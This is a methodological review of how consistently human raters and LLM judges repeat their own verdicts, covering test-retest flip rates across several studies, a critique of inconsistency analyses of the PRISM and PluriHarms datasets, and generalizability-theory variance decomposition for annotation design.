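Raters' standards can change between sessions. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, the person who re-rated images after six months seems to have become more sensitive to errors in how they represented the community. The researchers examined the images whose scores had changed and attributed the changes to this growing strictness, since the images were not ambiguous. In a test-retest study, all such changes would count as occasion noise, even though many were in the same direction and had the same cause.

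*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting gives annotators more opportunity to become careless or distracted, or to relax their standards as they tire.

Shuffling the items separately for each rater and session keeps fatigue from always affecting the same items. Scoring can also drift between sessions, so the order of versions must be counterbalanced, which is why the table above contains both "short, long" and "long, short". Suppose the longer version earns an extra point, and raters mark everything half a point lower in the second session. Scores rise by half a point when the version changes from short to long, and fall by one and a half when it changes from long to short. Exact repeats fall by half a point, and correcting for that drift recovers the one-point effect of length in either direction. If raters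 had instead learned to dislike padding, the experimenter could detect it because scores would fall more for long repeats than for short ones.

In *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, five emergency physicians read sets of images on three monitors, with a week between readings. The researchers shuffled the images before each reading and rotated the monitors among physicians and image sets, so that no monitor always came last. By contrast, in 15 of Haygood and colleagues' 68 experiments, every reader saw at least one condition at the same point in the order.

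To study learning itself, researchers can repeat items before and after the work that is supposed to cause it. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled the same texts before and after a main annotation task, and the researchers compared each person's two sets of labels. Occasion noise still affects this comparison, and having people label the same texts twice before the main task would help estimate how much.

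In *MARTER*, a paper on risky choices, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) use two time scales to separate drift in preferences from momentary error. Each choice appears at least twice within a session, scattered among similar choices, and returns in later sessions. Their models treat a reversal within one short session as random error, whereas a change between sessions may reflect a real change in preference. Earlier experiments had found fewer reversals between sessions close together in time, as expected if preferences drift gradually. Treating every reversal within a short session as error is a simplification, and memory of earlier answers could make the error look smaller than it is.

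Annotators can also drop out between sessions. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, 30 annotators began and 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. If the more careful annotators were more likely to return, the results will make annotators in general look more consistent than they are.

### Items picked because they looked unstable

When the budget is small, repeating only the items where trouble seems most likely can overstate how often a rater flips. Suppose a rater has the same 20% chance of flipping on every one of 1,000 items. After two showings, about 200 items will have flipped by chance. If an experimenter shows those 200 again and compares the new verdicts with the first ones, about half will differ, even though the true rate is still 20%. This happens because selecting items that flipped overrepresents first verdicts that differ from the rater's usual verdict on the item.

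Something similar may have happened in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. The further apart their scores for a text had been at first, the more each annotator's own score changed. Some of the texts with large gaps were probably hard to score. But a large gap is also more likely when one annotator has scored too high by chance and the other too low, and such scores tend to move closer together the next time.

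The experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing the repeated items at random, or by discarding the verdicts used for the selection and collecting two new ones. New verdicts remove the statistical illusion, but the results still apply only to the kind of item selected. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so their flip rates apply to contested texts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an LLM picked 15 of 100 candidate pairs per participant, choosing those in which using the person's stored memories had made the largest well-supported difference to the answer. Those pairs may have been easier to judge consistently than ordinary ones.

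### How many times to show each item

Showing each item twice is enough to estimate an average flip rate. Each item's verdict either changes or stays the same, and the errors from individual items average out over many items. If the true flip rate is 32%, an estimate from 100 items will typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

Showing an item to a rater twice gives very little information about that item. Suppose a rater approves a particular answer 80% of the time. Two showings will produce two approvals 64% of the time, one approval and one rejection 32% of the time, and two rejections 4% of the time, so the estimated approval probability will be 100%, 50% or 0%. A split therefore doesn't prove that the true probability is close to 50%. For this item, the typical error in the estimate is about 13 percentage points with ten showings and 8 with 25.

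Birnbaum and Wan also distinguish between studying groups and studying individuals. With many participants, they need only two presentations of each choice in one session, but to study one person, they need many sessions. Each extra showing also makes the item more familiar to a human rater, so it may be impossible to get 25 independent verdicts from one person. An LLM judge, however, can give each of the 25 verdicts in a separate conversation.

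### What a second rater can replace

Paying a second person to rate the items is easier than getting the first person back, and it avoids the problem of raters remembering their earlier verdicts. For some purposes it works just as well. For example, an experimenter can test whether length shifts verdicts on average by showing the short version to a random half of the raters and the long version to the other half. But differences between the raters then add to the noise, so the study needs more verdicts to detect the same shift than if each rater saw both versions.

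Comparing two raters can't measure the flip rate, for the same reason that a noise audit can't measure occasion noise. If two raters independently approve an item with probabilities p and q, their chance of disagreeing is the average of their flip rates plus (p − q)². Their disagreement rate is therefore an upper bound on their average flip rate, which could be anywhere below it. For example, two raters who toss coins disagree half the time, and so do two perfectly consistent raters who hold opposite views on half of the items.

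*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, asks each participant about the same 20 scenarios twice and gives more weight to those who repeat their answers. It uses this consistency to measure quality and doesn't count differences in taste as errors. In a project that rates answers, the same method would give the most weight to a rater who always picked the longer one.

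Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement together to explain why verdicts vary. If annotators repeat their own verdicts but disagree with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they also change their own verdicts, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators are careless. To test this, two researchers read the items and labeled them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The labels did not explain the agreement rates, and the two researchers had trouble agreeing on them. Measuring both kinds of agreement therefore shows how verdicts vary, but it has not yet been shown to reliably identify why.

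### Repeats with the order reversed

Experimenters sometimes disguise a repeated item by changing it slightly. In *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, a pathologist read the same microscope images in three sessions, more than two weeks apart, with the images rotated to a different angle each time. Rotation makes an image harder to recognize, but it also means a changed reading could come from the angle as well as from the pathologist.

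A study of AI-written text has the same ambiguity. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, similarity of form and similarity of meaning. Each person rated three of the pairs again, at least 12 items later, with the left and right answers swapped, which gave 24 repeats for each type of rating. The scores were identical in 16 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point.

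Qiu and colleagues conclude that their annotators were stable when the order of the answers was reversed, which is reasonable within limits. Similarity shouldn't depend on which answer is on the left, and occasion noise and order together changed the scores very little. Memory may have helped keep the scores stable, since annotators saw the pairs again within the same round. But the eight changed scores for overall similarity could have come from noise, the new order or both.

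Three exact repeats per person would have helped to separate random inconsistency from the effect of order. If about 16 of those 24 scores had also stayed the same, the reversal would have had no visible effect on stability. If 23 had stayed the same, order would probably explain most of the eight changes seen after the reversal. With so few repeats, only a large difference like this would be convincing.

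The ambiguity is worse when raters choose the better of two answers. A rater who decides by coin toss will choose a different answer on half of all repeats, whether or not the order is reversed. A rater who has firm opinions about half the pairs and picks the left answer in the rest will also choose a different answer on half of the reversed repeats, but never when the order stays the same.

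## How often do raters contradict themselves on the same item?

Crowdworkers, fingerprint examiners and people comparing AI answers changed between about a tenth and a third of their verdicts on average when researchers showed them the same item twice. An expert relabeling Sumerian myths changed about two-thirds of the labels. The rate depends heavily on how hard the items are and how many verdicts the raters can choose from, so a single figure for human inconsistency would not mean much.

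### People comparing AI answers

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the most direct evidence on how consistently people compare AI answers. Participants repeated their earlier verdict 68.0% of the time, but with only 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 77%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the comparisons are independent, and the ten participants supplied seven or eight each on average.

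Strong preferences are probably steadier than slight ones, but the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% can't establish this because it rests on only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones. If strength made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in six. The researchers still acted on the difference by testing their reward model only on comparisons in which the participant had called one answer much better.

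Some of the 24 changes may have been mild, because a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure to repeat the preference. The participants were also unusual raters, since they were judging answers to their own past questions.

Qiu and colleagues also measured agreement between people in their study of similarity ratings, which used near-repeats with the two answers swapped. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet individuals repeated their scores for meaning about as often as their scores for form (19 and 18 times out of 24). If that holds in a larger sample, people disagree about meaning mainly because they have different standards, rather than because each person is inconsistent.

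### People labeling text

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The second label matched the first 74.2% of the time. An earlier study of hate speech, also led by Abercrombie, found 74.5% over a similar interval. These were contested texts, and ordinary ones would probably produce fewer changes.

| Task | Number of labels | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement with another annotator |
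|---|---|---|---|
| Does the expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |

Abercrombie and colleagues expected the social tasks, offense and sentiment, to differ from the linguistic ones, but they found no such difference. They suggest that the two most consistent tasks had easier texts. Those tasks were also the only ones with just two labels. Someone labeling at random repeats a label half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Consistency was further above these chance rates for sentiment than for offense.

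The inconsistency was spread across all 16 annotators. The most consistent annotator repeated 81.5% of labels and the least consistent 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the group. With 200 texts each, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points even if all the annotators had been equally consistent.

The last two columns of the table are also close. Over all four tasks, annotators disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time and with each other 33.3% of the time. Two annotators with identical leanings would disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with their own earlier labels, so lasting differences between people are needed to explain only the remaining 7.5 points.

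An expert who designed the labeling scheme can be even less consistent. In Shvets's study of Sumerian myths, the expert's scheme divides a story into segments and assigns each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". Between readings, the expert placed the segment boundaries similarly (kappa was 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the myth) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29). Three families of language models scored 0.50 to 0.85 on labels, though their runs were nearly simultaneous.

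Many of the expert's changes followed a pattern. In one myth, a function that began at one point in one reading began exactly one step earlier or later in another 30 times, when chance would have produced about 12. A second myth showed a similar excess, 32 against 18, but the third showed none. Shvets designed this test after noticing the pattern, and counted shifts both ways, so the result does not show that the expert's labels moved in any one direction. It does suggest that a change of label can have more structure than a coin toss. (The next-but-one section takes up how much of such variation is predictable, including in perception experiments with repeated stimuli.)

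### Fingerprint examiners

The fingerprint examiners that Ulery and colleagues tested were more consistent. After seven months, they repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most changes were to or from an inconclusive verdict.

Examiners were much more consistent on easy comparisons than on hard ones, which these averages don't show. When examiners had declared a match and rated the comparison easy or moderate, they declared a match again 92% of the time, compared with 69% when they had rated it difficult. For decisions that the prints came from different fingers, the figures were 88% and 70%. On hard cases, trained professionals were about as consistent as the ten people comparing AI answers. The two tasks are too different for this similarity to mean much, but it is a reason not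 to treat the 90% as a measure of professional skill.

Examiners also had to decide whether each print was clear enough to use. Among 107 prints on which they had all agreed in the first test, at least one examiner later changed their decision on only three. Examiners repeated 93% of their decisions that a print was good enough to identify someone, 85% of their decisions that it was useless, and only 55% of their decisions that it fell in between. A researcher could therefore substantially change the overall flip rate by changing the mix of prints.

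The time between viewings mattered much less. Some examiners saw the same print twice during the original test, usually about a week apart, and repeated 92.2% of their decisions on whether it could be used to identify someone. After seven months the figure was 89.7%, so most of the inconsistency was already present within days.

### LLM judges

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three models with downloadable weights the same prompts three times, with the same settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Agreement was lower, with alpha between 0.27 and 0.56, on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which the judge reads two chatbots' conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie.

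Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Three verdicts have more chances to differ than two, so this figure can't be compared with self-agreement over two showings. In the other 38.7% of cases, at most one of the three pairs of runs agreed, so the average agreement between two runs was between 61% and 74%.

The obvious remedy is to turn off the random sampling that models use to choose their words. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that this slightly reduced agreement with human labels on the summary task. They describe a trade-off between consistency and performance, but the evidence for it is thin. Qwen 3's accuracy was 79.4% for an average single sampled run and 79.2% without sampling, and the other two models also lost less than one point. Taking the majority of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over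 a single run.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer items and many more trials. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. Yagubyan reports average flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9%, but defines a flip as a verdict that differs from the most common verdict on that question. If a judge prefers answer A 43 times and answer B 7 times, the flip rate is 14%, but two verdicts drawn at random from those 50 will differ about a quarter of the time.

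Ignoring ties, the chance that two of a judge's verdicts on the same question differ is between about 14% and 21%, averaged over all the questions. It can't be much higher because the instability was so uneven across questions. An average of 2.9% of verdicts differed from the most common one on 14 of the questions, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. The worst case was a reasoning question on which 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its most common one, which is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

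Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers, so the trials were not exact repeats. At temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's output, flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in how the provider runs the models. But if the order was still changing, a deterministic judge that always picked the first answer would also split its verdicts about evenly, as GPT-4.1-mini did on one question.

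The shuffling also makes it hard to interpret the paper's evidence of position bias, which is that "A" won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The paper uses "A" for both the answer shown first and the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, which can't always be the same when the order is shuffled. If "A" means the answer shown first, GPT-4o-mini must have chosen by position every time on the eight questions where it never flipped. If "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the 21 wins may show only a bias toward its own answers.

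With that caution about order in mind, the main results can go on roughly the same scale.

| Study | Raters | Time between verdicts | Presentation | How often two verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people | 3 days | Same | 32% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 people | 2 weeks | Same | 26% |
| Ulery and colleagues | 72 examiners | About 7 months | Same | 10–14% |
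| Qiu and colleagues | 8 people | Same round | Order reversed | 21–33% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3 on MT-Bench | Separate runs | Same | 26–39% |
| Yagubyan | 2 small OpenAI models | Separate runs | Order shuffled | 14–21% |

These rows can't be used to rank people against models, because no two of them use the same items. The judges in the last two rows are also well behind the current models. Shvets's results from summer 2026, which include Claude Opus 4.8 as a reader, show that newer models still change some of their labels when they reread a text, at least on an unfamiliar task with no right answer.

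Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Variation between scores for the same question made up 44.7% of the total variance, which Yagubyan describes as almost as much noise as signal. (Reliability coefficients elsewhere in the paper imply lower shares, 23% for one judge and 42% for the other.) The share depends heavily on the choice of answers. These all averaged above 9, so they differed little in quality, which made the noise a larger share of the variance. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the answers had ranged from terrible to excellent, with a standard deviation of 2 points in quality, the same noise would have made up only about 8% of the variance.

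Rewording the judge's instructions also affected its verdicts. Yagubyan wrote a second version with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording, since each majority was based on only 20 trials and some questions were close to evenly split.

### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

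Most of these studies repeated items on purpose, but Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for cases where one person had rated similar things differently. Besides PRISM, they used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

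Neither figure is a flip rate. People in PRISM rated answers, but the search for inconsistent pairs matched prompts, and a person can give different scores to different answers to the same prompt without contradicting themselves. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers.

When an appendix to the paper applies the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, 54.9% are inconsistent, not 19.9%. The rate hardly changes with the threshold, at 54.8% for pairs with identical prompts and about 53% for the less similar pairs. If rewording a prompt made people change their scores, the less similar pairs should have been inconsistent more often. The flat rate makes more sense if people were mostly responding to differences between the answers.

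The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged four of those pairs to be unequal in harm. In one such pair, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16. These four pairs account for 392 of the observations. In about 106 of them, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. The appendix classes these 106 as consistent, but the headline count of 240 includes them.

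For the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, people's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of 281 observations, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. These differences reflect both the change in wording and occasion noise.

Of the 65 PRISM pairs with identical answers, 44 also came from the same model, so they are exact repeats. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache 89 one time and 15 the other. But Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these 44 pairs can't be used to calculate a flip rate, because they were selected for their large score differences.

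They sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion to report. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to confusion or carelessness, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. As support, they note that all 18 cases involving generic exchanges, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes. But in classifying the cases, they considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, so this result was close to guaranteed.

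### Is the inconsistency "directionally biased"?

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency in these datasets is "systematic and directionally biased." An optimizer could exploit a directional error. Their main evidence is that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

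The measure of inconsistency here doesn't use repeated items. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed the variance of each person's scores within a theme. They divided this by the variance they would expect if they had picked the same number of that person's scores at random:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random group

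A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores for prompts on one theme are as spread out as their scores in general. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could equally be a sign of careful reading. For example, one person might rate every prompt that mentions self-injury at 90, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a request from somebody who wants to understand the risks to avoid them. The second person has a higher ratio and a lower average, but may be the better rater.

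Even if the ratio did measure inconsistency, the result compares different people. Raters with high ratios tend to be more lenient, but they may be consistently more lenient than others, without any one person's verdicts drifting toward leniency from one occasion to the next. Detecting drift would require the net shift on exact repeats, and for the 44 PRISM cases the researchers report the size of the differences but not how many scores went up and how many went down.

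Random answers could also produce this pattern. Suppose careful raters give a set of dangerous prompts an average of 75. Someone who answers half of them at random, anywhere between 0 and 100, will average 62.5 and seem more permissive. On harmless prompts, where careful raters average 10, the same person will average 30 and seem stricter. Separating the dangerous prompts from the harmless ones would show whether the less consistent raters are more lenient or just give scores closer to the middle of the scale.

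The ends of the scale are another possible cause. Dividing by each person's own expected variance is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale. It works if someone uses a narrower range throughout, but not if scores pile up at 100. In this invented example, the strict rater's scores are the lenient rater's plus 30, capped at 100.

| | Mild theme | Severe theme | Mean score | Average ratio |
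|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 10, 20, 30 | 70, 80, 90 | 50 | 0.086 |
| Strict rater | 40, 50, 60 | 100, 100, 100 | 75 | 0.063 |

The two raters see the same differences between prompts, yet the strict one has a lower ratio and would count as more consistent. Without the cap, the ratios would be equal. The effect reverses if a lenient rater's scores cluster at 0, so the cap may explain a lot of the correlation or very little. A simulation with the real scores could show how much it explains.

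The practical effects also look smaller than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean scores by over 13 points, but 13.19 is the difference between the means of the more and less consistent halves. Removing one half would move the overall mean by about half as much. The summary also claims that filtering reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers tested this by repeatedly drawing panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority changed on 17 prompts with panels from the more consistent half and on 11 with panels from the less consistent half. Removing any 50 people would probably reverse a few close verdicts, so the researchers also needed to compare these results with panels drawn from a random half.

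The three equivalent pairs give better evidence of direction, since the same people rated both wordings. For two of the pairs, the average scores were almost equal. The questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6.2 and 6.2, and those about finding flaws in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3. On the software pair, 22.2% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but their differences canceled out. In the third pair, the two requests for help with sabotaging a reactor, the first wording averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7.

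With 91 raters, random variation alone would rarely produce a gap of 15 points. If the differences on this pair were about as spread out as in the PluriHarms pairs overall, the standard error would be about 3 points. So the raters seem to have found the first wording more alarming, but it is less clear whether they were wrong to. Only one researcher judged the pairs equivalent, and the first request is to increase reactivity "rapidly" while "ignoring alarms", which a reasonable person might consider worse than maximizing power output.

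### Objections that Ghafouri and colleagues consider

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that more detailed statistical models of noise are available for handling inconsistent raters, and that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. But they argue that a model with a single kind of noise would not distinguish this person from someone who has no opinion or is responding to wording. They also argue that the noise leans toward permissive judgments, though this depends on the doubtful comparison between raters.

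They answer the objection that inconsistencies average out over enough data by arguing that some may be systematic, and that averaging may not remove those. The logic is sound, and the reactor pair is a possible example, but how common such cases are remains an open question.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of the data. The researchers say that inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks. They also could not predict the inconsistency ratio from raters' demographics, politics or psychological traits. But someone can pass an attention check and still skim a later item. The researchers themselves suspect this of one rater, who gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the user's question.

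They also say that human feedback may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, but note that people's preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation project. To measure individual consistency, they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That should be enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary raters. With 20 repeats, an estimate of one person's self-agreement will typically be off by about 10 points, more than twice the standard deviation among Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators.

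They concede that they don't know how common these inconsistencies are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

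## What does variance decomposition show, and what does it hide?

A flip rate covers only one source of variation in verdicts. Generalizability theory, a standard method in educational measurement, estimates how much each source contributes, including differences between items and between raters. These estimates indicate whether a project would gain more from extra raters or extra repeats. But this analysis can miss a bias that all the raters share, and such a bias can even make their scores look more reliable.

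### A score as a sum of effects

The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item + rater + rater-by-item + presentation + occasion + remainder

The item effect is the difference between an item's long-run average across all raters and the overall mean. The rater effect is a rater's general leniency or harshness, and the rater-by-item effect is that rater's lasting fondness or dislike for a particular item. Presentation and occasion effects are shifts in all the scores under a particular layout or on a particular day. The remainder is the part of a score that these effects don't account for.

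In the earlier invented example of two raters and two answers, rater A's first score of 8 for answer 1 breaks down into 5.5 (overall mean) + 0.5 (item) + 1 (rater) + 2 (rater-by-item) − 1 (remainder). The presentation and day terms are zero because the presentation never changed and the two days had the same average.

If the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance. The variance of the rater effects is level noise², the variance of the rater-by-item effects is stable pattern noise², and the variance between exact repeats is occasion noise². The variance of the item effects is the signal, because raters are there to detect differences between items.

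Researchers call each condition they vary a facet, and they can add a term for it. For LLM judges, the usual facets are the model, the wording of its instructions and the run. A condition that never varies gets no term of its own.

### Estimating the components

The cleanest design is a crossed one, in which every rater judges every item. Suppose five raters each score the same 100 items twice. For each source of variation, the researcher computes a mean square, which is the sum of the squared deviations due to that source divided by the number of deviations free to vary.

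The mean square for items is large if the items really differ. But raters' tastes and random errors also make the items' averages differ, so this mean square includes their variances too. The researcher separates the components by subtraction. In the table, I is the item variance, and L, P and O are level noise², stable pattern noise² and occasion noise². The last column assumes values of 4, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 for I, L, P and O.

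| Mean square | Expected value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats by the same rater | O | 1.5 |
| Rater-by-item | O + 2P | 4.5 |
| Raters | O + 2P + 200L | 204.5 |
| Items | O + 2P + 10I | 44.5 |

Each rater gives 2 verdicts per item and 200 in all, and each item receives 10 verdicts. Dividing by these counts gives P = (4.5 − 1.5)/2 = 1.5, L = (204.5 − 4.5)/200 = 1, and I = (44.5 − 4.5)/10 = 4.

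Observed mean squares differ from their expected values, and with few raters or items the subtraction can give a negative variance, which is impossible. For the two raters and two answers above, it gives a level noise² of −6. Researchers usually set negative estimates to zero. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM judges, did this for the variation between repeated answers from two of its five models.

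Variance estimates based on few raters also have wide margins of error. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), which uses simulated data, estimated the variance in severity among three LLM judges at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

### Reliability and the gain from more raters

Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from differences between items. For a single verdict in the example, it is 4/(4 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 0.50. This is the dependability coefficient, which suits cases where the level of a score matters, such as a pass mark. If only the ranking matters and the same raters judge every item, differences in severity cancel out. The generalizability coefficient therefore leaves out level noise and is 4/(4 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 0.57.

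Once researchers have the components, they can predict the reliability of designs they haven't tried. If r raters each give k verdicts on every item, the dependability of the average score is:

I / (I + L/r + P/r + O/(rk))

| Design | Verdicts per item | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one verdict | 1 | 0.50 |
| One rater, four verdicts | 4 | 0.58 |
| Two raters, two verdicts each | 4 | 0.71 |
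| Four raters, one verdict each | 4 | 0.80 |
| One rater, unlimited verdicts | – | 0.62 |

Asking the same rater again reduces only occasion noise, while adding raters reduces all three kinds of noise. It is therefore better to collect four verdicts by asking four people once each than by asking one person four times.

Raters' scores can be reliable for ranking items even when the level of the scores is not reliable. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven LLMs score 1,946 earnings calls by 501 companies on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between calls, 33.4% from some models scoring higher overall than others, and 32.2% from the rest. With those average shares, the mean of seven models would have a reliability of about 0.88 for ranking calls and 0.79 for the level of their scores.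 The averages hide large differences between measures, since differences between calls made up 74% of the variance for sentiment but only 4% for a count of specific words, even though the counting rule was explicit.

Reliability also depends on whether the researcher treats a facet as random or fixed. If the raters are a sample from a larger pool of possible raters, the rater facet is random and their individual tastes count as error. If the researcher cares only about these particular raters, the facet is fixed and their tastes, both shared and individual, become part of what the scores measure. For one fixed rater in the example, reliability is (4 + 1.5)/(4 + 1.5 + 1.5), or 0.79. This is how well the rater's first set of scores would predict a second set from the same rater. In Kishore's simulation, treating three LLM judges as fixed raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.93 to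 0.98, although the scores stayed the same. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate only as a claim about that panel.

### 208 judges and 16 cases

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), an early national study of US federal judges, could not separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise because each judge saw each case only once. Any noise audit with this design has the same limitation. Judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders, eight guilty of bank robbery and eight of fraud, based on seven facts about each case. The researchers interviewed 264 judges in 1979 and analyzed responses from 208. The average prison term was seven years.

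One study divided the variation in prison terms among cases, judges and interactions between the two. We can also estimate the variance components from its mean squares, which seem to be in squared years.

| Source | Share of variation | Mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 45% | 3,316 | (3,316 − 12)/208 = 15.9 |
| Judge (level noise²) | 21% | 116 | (116 − 12)/16 = 6.5 |
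| Judge-by-case (stable pattern noise² plus occasion noise²) | 34% | 12 | 12 |

Level noise is thus about 2.5 years, the square root of 6.5, and the last row corresponds to about 3.5 years.

At least two very different groups of judges could have produced that last row, with its mean square of 12. In the first, each judge has a firm personal view of each case and would pass the same sentences a month later. In the second, the judges differ only in general severity, but each sentence varies at random by about 3.5 years from one occasion to the next. If the judges sentenced the same offenders again, the mean square for repeats would be 0 in the first group and about 12 in the second.

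Clancy and colleagues recognized that a judge might sentence identical cases differently over time, but they did not study this and concluded that their figures probably understate the true disparity. That seems only partly right, because the last row already includes any random variation in a judge's sentences during the interview, and a judge who was in a harsh mood that day would add to the variation between judges.

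The features that the cases share offer a clue. If the whole 34% were occasion noise, it would spread evenly over the 15 independent comparisons that 16 cases allow, at about 2.3% each. Judges' different attitudes to robbery and fraud account for 11.7% of the variation, five times as much, and their different attitudes to a criminal record account for 4.8%. Four other features account for between 1.0% and 2.3% each. The nine remaining comparisons average about 1.2%. Even if those nine contain only occasion noise, occasion noise would make up at most about 19% of the total variation (15 × 1.2%), which leaves at least 15% for patterns in how judges treat kinds of case.

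These patterns lasted at least as long as one interview. A judge who had read about a violent robbery that morning might treat all eight robbers more harshly than usual, and only a second interview could show whether the harshness had passed.

### When a shared bias counts as signal

Suppose a random half of the items in the earlier example now have a feature that doesn't affect their merit, such as a confident tone, and that it raises every rater's score by 0.8. The raters are as noisy as before. A feature present in half the items has a variance of 1/4, so the item variance grows by 0.8² × 1/4 = 0.16. The analysis treats this added variance as signal even though it comes from bias, so the reliability of a single verdict rises from 0.50 to 4.16/8.16, or about 0.51.

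If every item has the feature, all scores rise by 0.8 and no variance component changes.

The increase from 0.50 to 0.51 holds when the feature is unrelated to quality. If quality follows a bell curve and the better half of the items have the confident tone, reliability rises to about 0.58. If the worse half have it, the bias narrows the gap between good and bad items, and reliability falls to about 0.42. So a researcher cannot tell from a rise or fall in reliability whether the raters share a bias.

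A bias may also affect only some raters. If half of them add 1.6 points for confidence and the other half ignore it, the average shift is still 0.8. In the random-half design, this adds 0.16 to each of three terms: item variance, level noise² and stable pattern noise². The two noise terms, which make up two-thirds of the added variance, look like ordinary disagreement between raters, although all of the added variance comes from one feature.

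An experimenter can expose the bias by making a confident and a plain version of every item and having the raters score both.

| Items with the feature | Change in overall mean | Item variance | Visible effect of presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | None |
| A random half | +0.4 | 4.16 | None |
| All | +0.8 | 4 | None |
| All, each in both versions | +0.4 | 4 | 0.8 points |

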